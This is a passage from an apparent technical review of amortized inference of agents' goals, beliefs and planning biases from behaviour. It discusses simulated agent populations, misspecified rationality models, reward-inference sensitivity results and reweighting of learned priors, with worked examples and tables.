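The baseline estimates preferences from visit counts, so it is only an approximate upper limit, and the network slightly outperforms it in the middle of the path. Near the end, the baseline does much better because it can infer which destination fits the whole route, whereas the network averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one. The baseline also does better with new agents and half the path, scoring 40.4% to the network's 36.1%.

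The belief output is much weaker. On validation trips it got 76.1% of the entries right, but answering "open" every time would get about 86.5% right, because agents think only about 13.5% of places are closed. The *F1 score* for closed places is a more useful measure. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "closed" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of places the agent thinks are closed that the network finds). The network scored 33.3%. Answering "open" every time scores zero, as Doering and colleagues note, but answering "closed" every time would score about 24%, so the network has learned something about beliefs, but not much.

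Doering and colleagues attribute the low score largely to the shortage of closed places in the data. When they trained and tested with more false beliefs, so that agents believed roughly 30% of places were closed, the score on test trips rose from 39% to 52%. But the score for always answering "closed" also rose, from 24% to 46%, so the higher score is weak evidence that the network got better at recognising false beliefs.

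Removing both the belief output and the part of the network that reads recent trips changed goal accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire output lowered it substantially. Doering and colleagues reply that the belief output is there to answer questions the smaller network can't, such as where the agent would go if it thought a place was closed. That is a fair reason to have the output, but because goal accuracy barely depends on it, good goal predictions are hardly any evidence that the inferred beliefs are right.

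To test whether the output could help answer such questions, they changed the network's estimates halfway along a path. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 percentage points for the training agents and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, an agent that thinks a place is closed never goes there, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Changes to the desire output had larger effects. Replacing an agent's estimated preferences with the average profile of agents on trips in another category raised the probability of that category by about 15 points.

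One reason for the small effect of beliefs may be that the goal output also uses the current path, which already points towards the destination. Information can also pass through a labelled output without belonging to its label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, discusses this for networks that predict human-readable concepts on the way to a final answer. Leakage occurs when a concept's output $\hat C$ carries more information about the answer $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does:

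$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because the labelled concepts rarely cover everything the answer depends on. That is reasonable if the aim is an accurate answer, but leakage calls for caution if the aim is to learn what an agent believes. The goal loss also trains the belief output, so a low belief value for a café could partly reflect the agent's preference for the canteen.

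### The café an agent stops visiting

Suppose an agent makes 40% of its trips for food and half of those to one café, so the café gets one trip in five. If the visits stop, the agent may think the café has closed, or it may have lost interest in the café and now divide those visits among the other three food places in proportion to how much it likes them.

In the formula for choosing a destination, the false belief sets the café's $b_v$ to 0, and the loss of interest sets its $P(v\mid d)$ to 0. Either way, the product of the two terms is 0 and the other places get the same shares, so later trips can't change the odds between the two explanations.

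In Doering and colleagues' population, preferences never change. The first of the four food places is one that the agent thinks is closed in two of the eight configurations. Treat these as equally common, let the café be that place, and count only whether each trip goes there. An agent that thinks the café is open would skip it on five recent trips in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. The probability that it thinks the café is closed is then

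$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times 0.8^5}=50\%$$

and after 20 trips it is 97%. The table compares this with other populations in which a quarter of the agents have also stopped visiting the café for good. The remaining probability in each case is that nothing has changed and the agent has skipped the café by chance.

| Population: thinks it closed / lost interest | After 5 trips: thinks it closed / lost interest | After 20 trips: thinks it closed / lost interest |
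|---|---|---|
| 25% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| 0% / 25% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 97% |
| 12.5% / 12.5% | 25% / 25% | 48% / 48% |
| 5% / 20% | 10% / 40% | 19% / 77% |

When an agent stops visiting a café, observing more trips rules out chance, but the designer's rule determines whether a belief or a preference explains the change. The agent must think the café is closed if its preferences are fixed and its beliefs change, but it must have lost interest if its beliefs are true and its preferences change. The same group has used both rules. One test in *HiVAE* gives pedestrians new preferences but no false beliefs, so a pedestrian who stops visiting a café in that test has lost interest in it.

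The exact configurations matter too. In the training population, every agent that thinks the first food place is closed also thinks the second is closed, and no agent thinks the fourth is closed. If an agent stopped visiting the fourth, an ideal network with this prior would attribute that to chance, no matter how long it continued. One of the two configurations kept for testing includes an agent that thinks the fourth food place is closed.

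The calculation also suggests why the belief output did poorly. An agent goes to the average place on only one trip in 24. If it made five trips without visiting such a place, the probability that it thinks the place is closed would rise only from 13.5% to 16%.

Some ways of losing interest in the café would change the agent's trips differently from believing it is closed. If the agent spread its café visits over everything else it likes, food would fall from 40% of its trips to 25%. An agent that thinks the café is closed still makes 40% of its trips for food, because the program picks the category before it checks what is open. But the designer chose that rule too, and a real person who thinks the café is closed may well eat at home.

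Doering and colleagues write that an observer, like their network, would take a drop in visits as evidence that the agent thinks a place is closed. People don't always agree on such explanations. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people an agent that ended up at the farther of two donut shops and asked them to explain its path. Some wrote that it didn't know about the nearer shop, and others that it liked the farther one more. Evans and colleagues' Bayesian model also gave weight to both explanations.

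That model has a joint posterior over beliefs and preferences, so it can represent that one explanation makes the other unnecessary, which separate outputs can't do. In the third row of the table, after 20 trips, a network with one output for each explanation would give each a probability of 48%. A user who treated them as independent would calculate a 27% chance that neither was true, when the correct figure is 3%.

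Doering and colleagues "make no claim of unsupervised identifiability", meaning they don't claim that behaviour alone could determine an agent's beliefs and desires. They can check the network's answers against labels because the simulator recorded the agents' true beliefs and desires.

### Labels without a simulator

Economists face the café problem whenever they infer preferences from choices made with partial information. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. He proposes instead to ask people what they expect.

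*BOSS* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) based its labels on what people said they had in mind. In each of ten pairs, one person had an object such as a bottle of wine and had to get the other to pick a matching tool without speaking to them. Both wore headphones playing white noise and said aloud which object they had in mind whenever it changed. Annotators used the recordings to label each video frame. The best network chose the right object out of 27 options 24% of the time, compared with 3.7% for guessing. Duan and colleagues accept that the labels are imperfect because people take time to react. Like the simulated agents' statements, the spoken words are reports that accompany the action and aren't necessarily what caused it.

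Most recordings of behaviour come with no such commentary. Oguntola and colleagues had 75 recordings of people searching a damaged building for victims in the game Minecraft, but no record of where each person meant to go, so they made the labels with a planner. Hand-written rules turned what each player had seen into a map of beliefs. For each map, the program drew possible destinations from a prior and used A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, to find the move towards each one. A network then learned to infer the destination from the beliefs and the move.

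Oguntola and colleagues then used this network to label the human players' moves, combining its output with the place the player went next when that was known. The labels for real people came partly from a simulated planner that takes no wrong turns. If a player turned left by mistake, the network would tend to infer a destination that made left the correct turn.

The belief map also covers only locations. The researchers hadn't told some players that critically injured victims were worth 30 points and other victims 10. If one of these players walked past a critical victim out of ignorance, the map couldn't represent that ignorance, and the model would label the difference in behavior as desire.

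Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes for labels in real movement data. For desires, they would group the places a person visits, reasoning that people's destinations reveal their preferences. This would give the wrong answer in the café case, where someone who thinks the café is closed appears to prefer the canteen. For beliefs, they propose looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement of a disruption. An announcement changes what people know, presumably without changing what they want, so it could help distinguish beliefs from desires. A notice saying the café was open would bring back a customer who had thought it closed but probably not one who had lost interest, unless the notice also worked as an advertisement.

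## Experiments that change the assumed agent and measure the inferred goal

In a simulation, researchers know what the observed agent wants. They can therefore keep its behaviour fixed, change what the observer assumes about the agent's planner, and measure how much the inferred goal changes.

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, although their observer infers a goal through many small corrections rather than in one pass through a network. They first trained a network to plan like a set of simulated agents, taking a maze and a reward function and producing a policy. To infer a new agent's reward function, they froze the network's weights, guessed a reward for every square, and adjusted the guess step by step by gradient descent until the network's policy matched the agent's. The simulated agents again supply the assumption about planning, but no population of goals acts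 as a prior, because the guess can give any reward to any square.

Shah and colleagues used 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: the Naive and Sophisticated discounters from the donut example, a myopic planner with a short horizon, an overconfident planner that underestimates the chance of slipping, and an underconfident planner that overestimates it. Each also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, for twelve demonstrators in all. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers computed the best plan for it and measured the true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

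The table compares two networks that differ only in the simulated agents used to train them.

| Demonstrator | Network trained on optimal agents | Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six without noise | 86.6% | 74.6% |
| Average of the six with noise | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5% | 90.7% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% |
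| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% |

For the demonstrator with noise and no other bias, changing the training agents raised the score from 8.5% to 90.7%. A network trained only on perfect planners can't model a wrong turn as a mistake, so gradient descent presumably adjusts the rewards to make the wrong turn worthwhile. But the same network's score barely fell when the demonstrator was underconfident as well as noisy.

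The overall averages depend on the mix of demonstrators, half of which were noisy. On the demonstrators without noise, the network trained on optimal agents scored 12 points higher. If fewer than about a quarter of the demonstrators had been noisy, it would also have had the higher overall average.

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner from the demonstrators. In one version, they supplied the true reward functions for 7,000 of a demonstrator's 8,000 policies, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. This earned 89.5% on average. A second version, which had none of the demonstrator's true rewards, started with a network trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. It earned 86.4%.

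The network only approximates planning, which lowers its score. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, against 87.3% for the network trained on optimal agents. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That is right for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner always beat both learned ones. But the exact planner assumes an optimal agent, and it scored only 8.7% on the demonstrator whose only flaw was noise and 71.9% on average. An exact planner that accounted for noise would have been a fairer comparison, but their tables don't include one.

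### Better predictions from the wrong goal

The second version depends on its starting point. Shah and colleagues repeated it without the training on simulated optimal agents, and the average reward fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. They also measured how well each version predicted the demonstrator's moves in new mazes, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

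| How the planner and rewards were fitted | Reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Together, starting from simulated optimal agents | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| In turns, starting from simulated optimal agents | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| In turns, without that start | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Exact planner, rewards only | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The version in the second row inferred a nearly worthless reward function and made the best predictions. It also predicted best for each of the other eleven demonstrators, by at least five percentage points over the version in the first row. The exact planner did the opposite, with the best reward function and the worst predictions. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every accuracy in the table, but this doesn't obviously explain why the exact planner's is so much lower than the rest.)

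The table gives the same 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for all twelve demonstrators. This is hard to explain if the inferred rewards reflected the demonstrators' behaviour at all, and it may be a mistake in the table. The conclusion doesn't depend on this figure. When the researchers alternated between fitting the planner and fitting the rewards, the scores varied between demonstrators. The two versions predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves about equally well, although one earned 86.2% and the other lost reward.

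Testing on new mazes can't reveal this kind of error. For example, the sign-flipped version of an agent described by Armstrong and Mindermann makes the same moves as the original in every maze, but maximizing its reward function may produce the worst possible result. Training on simulated optimal agents starts the network near a planner that seeks higher rewards. Without that starting point, the loss doesn't favor such a planner over one that treats rewards in some other way.

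Predictive accuracy therefore can't validate a decomposition. The ToMnet predicted new agents almost as well as its training agents, which is good evidence that it had learned their behaviour, but not evidence of how it would divide that behaviour between wants and planning. Researchers who study real people can usually fill in only the right-hand column of the table, because the other requires the true rewards.

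### When inference does worse than the prior

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the problem of approximate planning by using environments small enough for exact Bayesian inference. They generated biased agents by changing one part at a time of the update that value iteration repeats:

$$V(s)\leftarrow \max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

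Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of each next state, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average produces a noisy agent. Changing $P$ produces an optimistic agent or one with an illusion of control. Changing $r$ can make the agent weigh losses more heavily than gains, and changing the sum in the brackets can make it care only about the best moment of an experience. Lowering $\gamma$, or stopping after a few updates, makes the agent short-sighted.

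The main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer saw up to 30 steps of the agent's behaviour, and its loss was the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward function. When the observer wrongly assumed that the agent was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were much worse. Chan and colleagues report that in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

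Watching an agent can leave an observer with worse predictions than not watching. Suppose a nearby object is worth 1, and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. A short-sighted agent takes the nearby object either way, so its choice provides no information about the distant one. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=2$, and ignores the effort of walking, expects that choice 88% of the time if the distant object is worth 0 and 2% of the time if it is worth 3. After seeing the choice, the observer assigns only a 2% probability to the distant object being worth 3. The observer's log loss is 0.02 if the object is worth 0 and 3.9 if it is worth 3, or about 2.0 on average, compared with 0.69 without watching. Seeing the agent make the same choice again raises the average loss to 3.9.

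The assumption doesn't have to be exactly right to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a low discount factor, did better than one who treated the agent as merely noisy. A designer who suspects that people are short-sighted can therefore gain from adding agents with approximately that bias to a population. Choosing the wrong kind of bias is more dangerous than misjudging its strength. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting rather than a bad time estimate might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

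Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about an agent's goal than perfect planning does. They simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars whichever reward function it had, and an observer who knew the planning horizon gained 0.004 nats of information about the reward function, out of a possible 1.386. When the driver planned three steps ahead, it drove off the road to overtake if its reward function strongly favoured speed. With this shorter horizon, the observer gained 0.696 nats, about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

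The driving test also shows how much the choice of score matters. Another algorithm, applied to the seven-step driver, inferred a reward function that barely resembled the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match), yet planning with it still earned a normalised return of 0.86. Because a plan can do well in one environment even when the inferred reward function is inaccurate, scores that measure the plan, like those of Shah and colleagues, may overstate the accuracy of the inferred goal.

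### Fitting a rationality level

The Boltzmann observer in those tests had a fixed $\beta$ of 10, which treats the agent as quite reliable. Some of the harm may have come from that value rather than the formula. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an observer gains by estimating $\beta$ first.

A simulated person pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The observer calibrated $\beta$ by choosing the value that made this feedback most probable, then used that value to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. The experiment compared this observer with one that used a default $\beta$ of 1 and one that had a perfect model of the person's bias.

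The fitted $\beta$ led to better plans than the default when the demonstrations came from short-sighted people or from people who cared mainly about the most intense moment, but it made no difference for optimists. Even with the fitted $\beta$, the observer often did much worse than the one with the perfect model. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for an optimist varied with what the optimist wanted, so a value fitted on one goal didn't work well for another. The best $\beta$ was more stable for short-sighted people, but as in the mazes, a good fit to behaviour did not guarantee the right goal. With a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational agent could match their behaviour almost perfectly, but an observer that assumed such an agent still inferred the goal less well than one that knew the bias, because many other reward functions matched the behaviour about as well.

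Setting $\beta$ too high can mislead an observer more than setting it too low. Suppose a person likes orange (worth 1) better than green (worth 0) but picks green once by mistake, and the observer initially thought either preference equally likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the observer still gives the true preference a probability of 38%. With $\beta=2$ the probability is 12%, and with $\beta=10$ it is less than 0.005%. If the person had picked orange, all three observers would have favoured the true preference, and a low $\beta$ would only have made them less sure of it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low $\beta$ when a good estimate isn't available. The same reasoning applies to choosing how error-prone to make the simulated agents.

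A study with seven people gave similar results. Participants steered through a grid with slippery controls, which made good demonstrations difficult, and compared pairs of routes, which was easy. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the demonstrations but made no real difference to the comparisons, where people were already close to optimal.

Calibration requires somebody to know what the person wants during the calibration tasks. Ghosal and colleagues accept that giving a person a known reward function may be difficult outside an experiment. Their method and the better of the two learned planners in the maze experiments both depend on known goals. A person may also be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with one of their own.

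### How small an error has to be

No simulated population will match people exactly, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a small mismatch can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The paper measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed policy, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a true policy within that limit that makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the most likely ones under that true policy.

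In one of their examples, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 says which end it prefers. The observer sees the agent pick 0.9, assumes it is Boltzmann-rational, and concludes that $\theta$ is high. But suppose that agents with $\theta$ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than assumed to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. They still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence between their true and assumed behaviour is only about 0.01. An observer who knew about this quirk would conclude from the same choice that $\theta$ is low.

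Hong and colleagues consider this sort of agent unlikely, since its quirk falls exactly on the action that the observer happens to see. The construction also needs continuous actions, because it hides the quirk in a tiny change to an action, and someone choosing among five moves in a maze can't make such a change.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under stronger conditions. The main one is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at least at some fixed rate $c$. Roughly, once an increase in a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. If the true and assumed policies both satisfy this, then

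$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ is the true policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. The bound is linear, but in the squared error. With $c=1$, a divergence of 0.02 allows a typical error of 0.2 in the parameters, and halving that error takes a divergence four times smaller.

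The theorem also assumes that the data single out one reward function once the true policy model is known, so it leaves out the ambiguity between wants and planning. Log-concavity can fail too, and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where it does. For particular biases, the constants can be too large to be useful. They bound the divergence due to a wrong discount factor by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

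where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and an observer who assumes 0.9 when the agent's discount factor is 0.8, this comes to 50, far more than such policies could ever differ.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the constants. In three small grids, a simulated agent underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the divergence. The error also grew smoothly in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad and the observer must infer the pad's position.

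Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate all ten and gave the observer a model that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. Inference improved as the human policy's share of the mixture grew. This partly follows from the setup, because at a full share the observer's model is the human policy itself. The lack of any sudden jump in error along the way is more informative. However, a designer who improves a simulated population by adding one bias at a time won't necessarily approach real behaviour so directly.

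In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors in the assumed agent model are harmless given unlimited data. Besides the Boltzmann and perfect-planner assumptions, they analyse a third common model, *maximum causal entropy*, in which an agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the inferred reward has to rank every policy correctly, the only harmless error in this model is a wrong bonus size, much as the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong $\beta$.

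None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions do. Suppose an agent can take an object worth 1 now or one worth 5 after three more steps, and halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. The later object is worth 0.625 to it now, so it takes the first. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later object is worth less than $1/0.9^3$, or 1.37. If an assistant then plans patiently on the agent's behalf, it will fetch the wrong object.

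Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also point out that their standard is strict, because it requires exactly the right set of best policies, and a nearly correct discount factor will presumably give nearly correct answers. If each possible reward function rewards only a single transition between states, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it is harmless. A mistake about planning can therefore go unnoticed when the simulated agents have very simple goals, even if it would show up with more complicated ones.

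### Whether a wider population helps

Since assuming the wrong planner does so much harm, a designer might include many kinds of planner and have the network infer which one it is observing. Even an ideal network would then learn less about goals from some behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent's walk to a nearby blue object is weaker evidence that it prefers that object if more of the agents go to the nearest object regardless of preference. A real network also has to learn to tell the planners apart.

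Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide population of training partners in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained one cook to work with partners it had not trained with. Four existing methods each supplied 36 training partners. To make a fifth population varied, they set up a grid of 1,000 cells according to how often the cooks fetched onions, fetched dishes and filled the pot, and tried to find the best team for each cell. The table gives averages over six kitchens.

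| How the training partners were made | Spread of sub-tasks | Spread of skill | Loss from a partner swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate search for variety | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| Random rewards for sub-tasks | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Saved at three stages of training | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Trained to follow varied paths | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
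| Trained to choose varied actions | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |

The cook trained on the population with the widest spread of sub-tasks performed worst, probably because it had learned a routine that ignored its partner. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced the cook's partner with another training partner and measured how much the score dropped. The score should drop if a cook has adapted to its first partner, but this cook's score did not.

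This is a useful warning, but weak evidence that variety itself does harm. There were only five populations, and the negative correlation between the spread of sub-tasks and the final score (−0.4) comes from the deliberately varied one. That population also had by far the smallest spread of skill, and its agents were copies of one trained network that differed only in their last layer. The partners in the final test came from a method much like the random rewards in the second row. The cook trained with that row's population may have scored best because its training partners resembled the test partners, as we would expect if the training population acts as a prior. The experiment also measured cooperation, and a cook can infer its partner's goal correctly but still cooperate badly.

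Giving simulated partners random rewards also assumes that their habits come from those rewards. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which makes its partners in a similar way, describes added random rewards as a model of implicit biases. A partner that habitually fetches onions then does so because it is rewarded for fetching them, just as the ToMnet's agents walked to the nearest object because each move carried a large penalty. A network trained to report these partners' rewards would learn to report the habit as something they want.

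### Simulated people in training assistants

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of simulating a person on a much larger problem. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. One output of its network gives the probability of each block type at each location, and training minimises the negative log probability of the true plan. The assistant therefore learns amortized goal inference from whatever simulated person it trains with.

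Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people. Two used reinforcement learning to build the house as well as they could, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real people, and three more combined imitation with planning. The table shows the first two and, from each group of three, the version trained on all the recordings. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions of real people's moves.

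| Simulated person | Cross-entropy when people build alone | House built after 3 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Planner using tree search | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational builder was the worst predictor and finished most of the house while real people were still on the first quarter. The pure imitation builder predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated.

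The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with simulated people that combined imitation with planning did best overall, both in how much of the house got built and how few actions the simulated person had to take. Again, the simulated person that predicted human moves most accurately was not the most useful one to train with, although it predicted only slightly better. Three of the eight simulated people in these tests also combined imitation with planning, which may have favoured assistants trained with that kind.

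Real people then tried the assistant trained with the builder in the fourth row. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to copy a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human helper got 4.0. This is good evidence that a network trained with a simulated person can help real people, but it doesn't show how much the choice of simulated person mattered, because the participants didn't try assistants trained with any of the other seven simulated builders.

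*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) made a comparison of this kind for chat assistants. It trained one assistant with a language model role-playing a user and another with a model trained on real users' behaviour, then tested both with people. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 57.3% (±3.8 points) of the comparisons. An earlier paper, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), found that language models trained to be assistants simulate users poorly, and that existing assistants did worse when they talked to a model built to behave like a user. Both papers measure how well the assistant does its job, so their results can't show whether it understood what the user wanted or only learned how users write.

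## Inspecting and changing the prior after training

So far, changing the assumed agent has meant retraining the network. Someone who has only the trained network can still measure much of its prior by testing it on well-chosen inputs, and can sometimes change that prior without rerunning the simulator.

### Reading the prior from the network's answers

The simplest way to inspect the prior is to ask the network for an agent's goal without showing it any of the agent's behaviour. Without evidence, Bayes' rule returns the prior, so a well-trained network's answer shows what share of its training agents favoured each goal. This test works only if training included empty histories, as the ToMnet's did.

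An empty history can hide large differences between priors, though. For example, the correct prediction before any observation is the same for near-deterministic random agents as for more varied ones. After one observed step, the chance of a repeat is 96% for the near-deterministic agents and 25% for the others. Ambiguous behaviour, which several kinds of agent could have produced, therefore reveals more about the prior.

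In the nearest-object example, a share $e$ of the agents take the nearest of four objects and the rest walk to their favourite. Before any walk, each object is the favourite with probability 25%, whatever $e$ is. But a network that outputs favourites should give blue a probability of $P=1/(1+3e)$ after one walk to a nearby blue object, so a user can solve for the share:

$$e=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

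An answer of 62.5% implies that $e$ is 0.2. For a network that predicts only behaviour, an empty history is enough to infer $e$, because an unknown agent goes to the nearest object with probability $(1+3e)/4$, which is 40% for $e=0.2$ and 26.5% for $e=0.02$.

Repeating the test with each colour can reveal dependence between goals and planners. Suppose each colour is the favourite of a quarter of all agents, and 20% of agents are nearest-takers, none of whom like blue best and who are evenly divided among the other three favourites. When an agent walks to a nearby object, the probability that the object's colour is its favourite is then 56% for blue and 65% for any other colour. The formula converts these probabilities into nearest-taker shares of 0.27 and 0.18, so no single $e$ could produce both.

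The most direct way to read the prior is to give the network behaviour that two explanations predict equally well, because such behaviour leaves their prior odds unchanged. In the earlier example, high-penalty agents outnumbered short-sighted ones by four to one and took the same paths, so an ideal network would answer 80% and 20%, which reveals that ratio. This method requires a network with an output for the planner.

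All these readings reflect training error as well as the designer's choices. Anyone who compares networks trained on different populations should therefore keep the architecture, the mazes and the test walks the same, and train several copies on each population. If copies trained on the same population differ as much as copies trained on different ones, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

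It also helps to distinguish a change in the numbers from a change in the conclusion, as *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues, 2023) does for statistical models generally. After the agent walks to the nearby blue object, blue is its most likely favourite for every $e$ below 1, so that conclusion is robust. But in a maze with blue far away and pink close by, the predicted probability that the agent returns to blue is 92% if $e=0.02$ and 6% if $e=0.8$, so that prediction depends heavily on $e$.

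Standard validation won't reveal a badly chosen population. In *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for amortized inference, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe a common calibration check. The true value should fall inside a network's 90% regions 90% of the time. The check uses new cases from the simulator used for training, so an ideal network passes it whatever the value of $e$. They warn that passing doesn't prove the posterior correct. For example, a network that ignored every walk and always gave each favourite 25% would be perfectly calibrated.

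### The reweighting rule

Suppose a user learns that a network's population had $e=0.2$ and believes that 0.02 would be more realistic. Let $\theta$ be a complete description of an agent, including its goal, beliefs and planner, and let $h$ be its observed behaviour. The simulator still determines $p(h\mid\theta)$, and only the prior changes, from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
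p_{\text{new}}(\theta\mid h) &\propto p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,p(h\mid\theta)\\
&=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\;p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,p(h\mid\theta)\\
&\propto\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\;p_{\text{old}}(\theta\mid h)
\end{aligned}
$$

The user multiplies each of the network's posterior probabilities by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *PriorGuide* starts from the same identity. Here it is for the agent that walked to the nearby blue object:

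| Agent | Posterior with $e=0.2$ | Ratio of priors | Product | Posterior with $e=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to its favourite, which is blue | 0.500 | 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 | 0.6125 | 0.925 |
| Takes the nearest, likes blue best | 0.125 | 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.019 |
| Takes the nearest, likes another best | 0.375 | 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.057 |

The probability that the agent is a nearest-taker falls from 0.5 to about 0.075, and the probability that it likes blue best rises from 0.625 to 0.94. A network trained from the start on the second population would give the same answers if both networks were ideal.

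The calculation needs a posterior over goals and planners together. A network that outputs only the favourite gives blue a probability of 0.625. Since the share of agents with each favourite hasn't changed, every ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 0.625, which is wrong. The rule assumes that the likelihood of the behaviour under each description stays fixed, but when a description contains only a goal, that likelihood depends on the planners in the population. For an agent that likes another object best, the probability of walking to the nearby blue one is $e$, so it drops from 0.2 to 0.02. A network like the ToMnet, which outputs only predicted behaviour, has the same problem, because its predictions already average over the different kinds of agent.

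Reweighting also can't add agents that were missing from the training population. If that population had no nearest-takers, their posterior probability is zero after every walk, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The only remedy is to simulate some nearest-takers and retrain the network.

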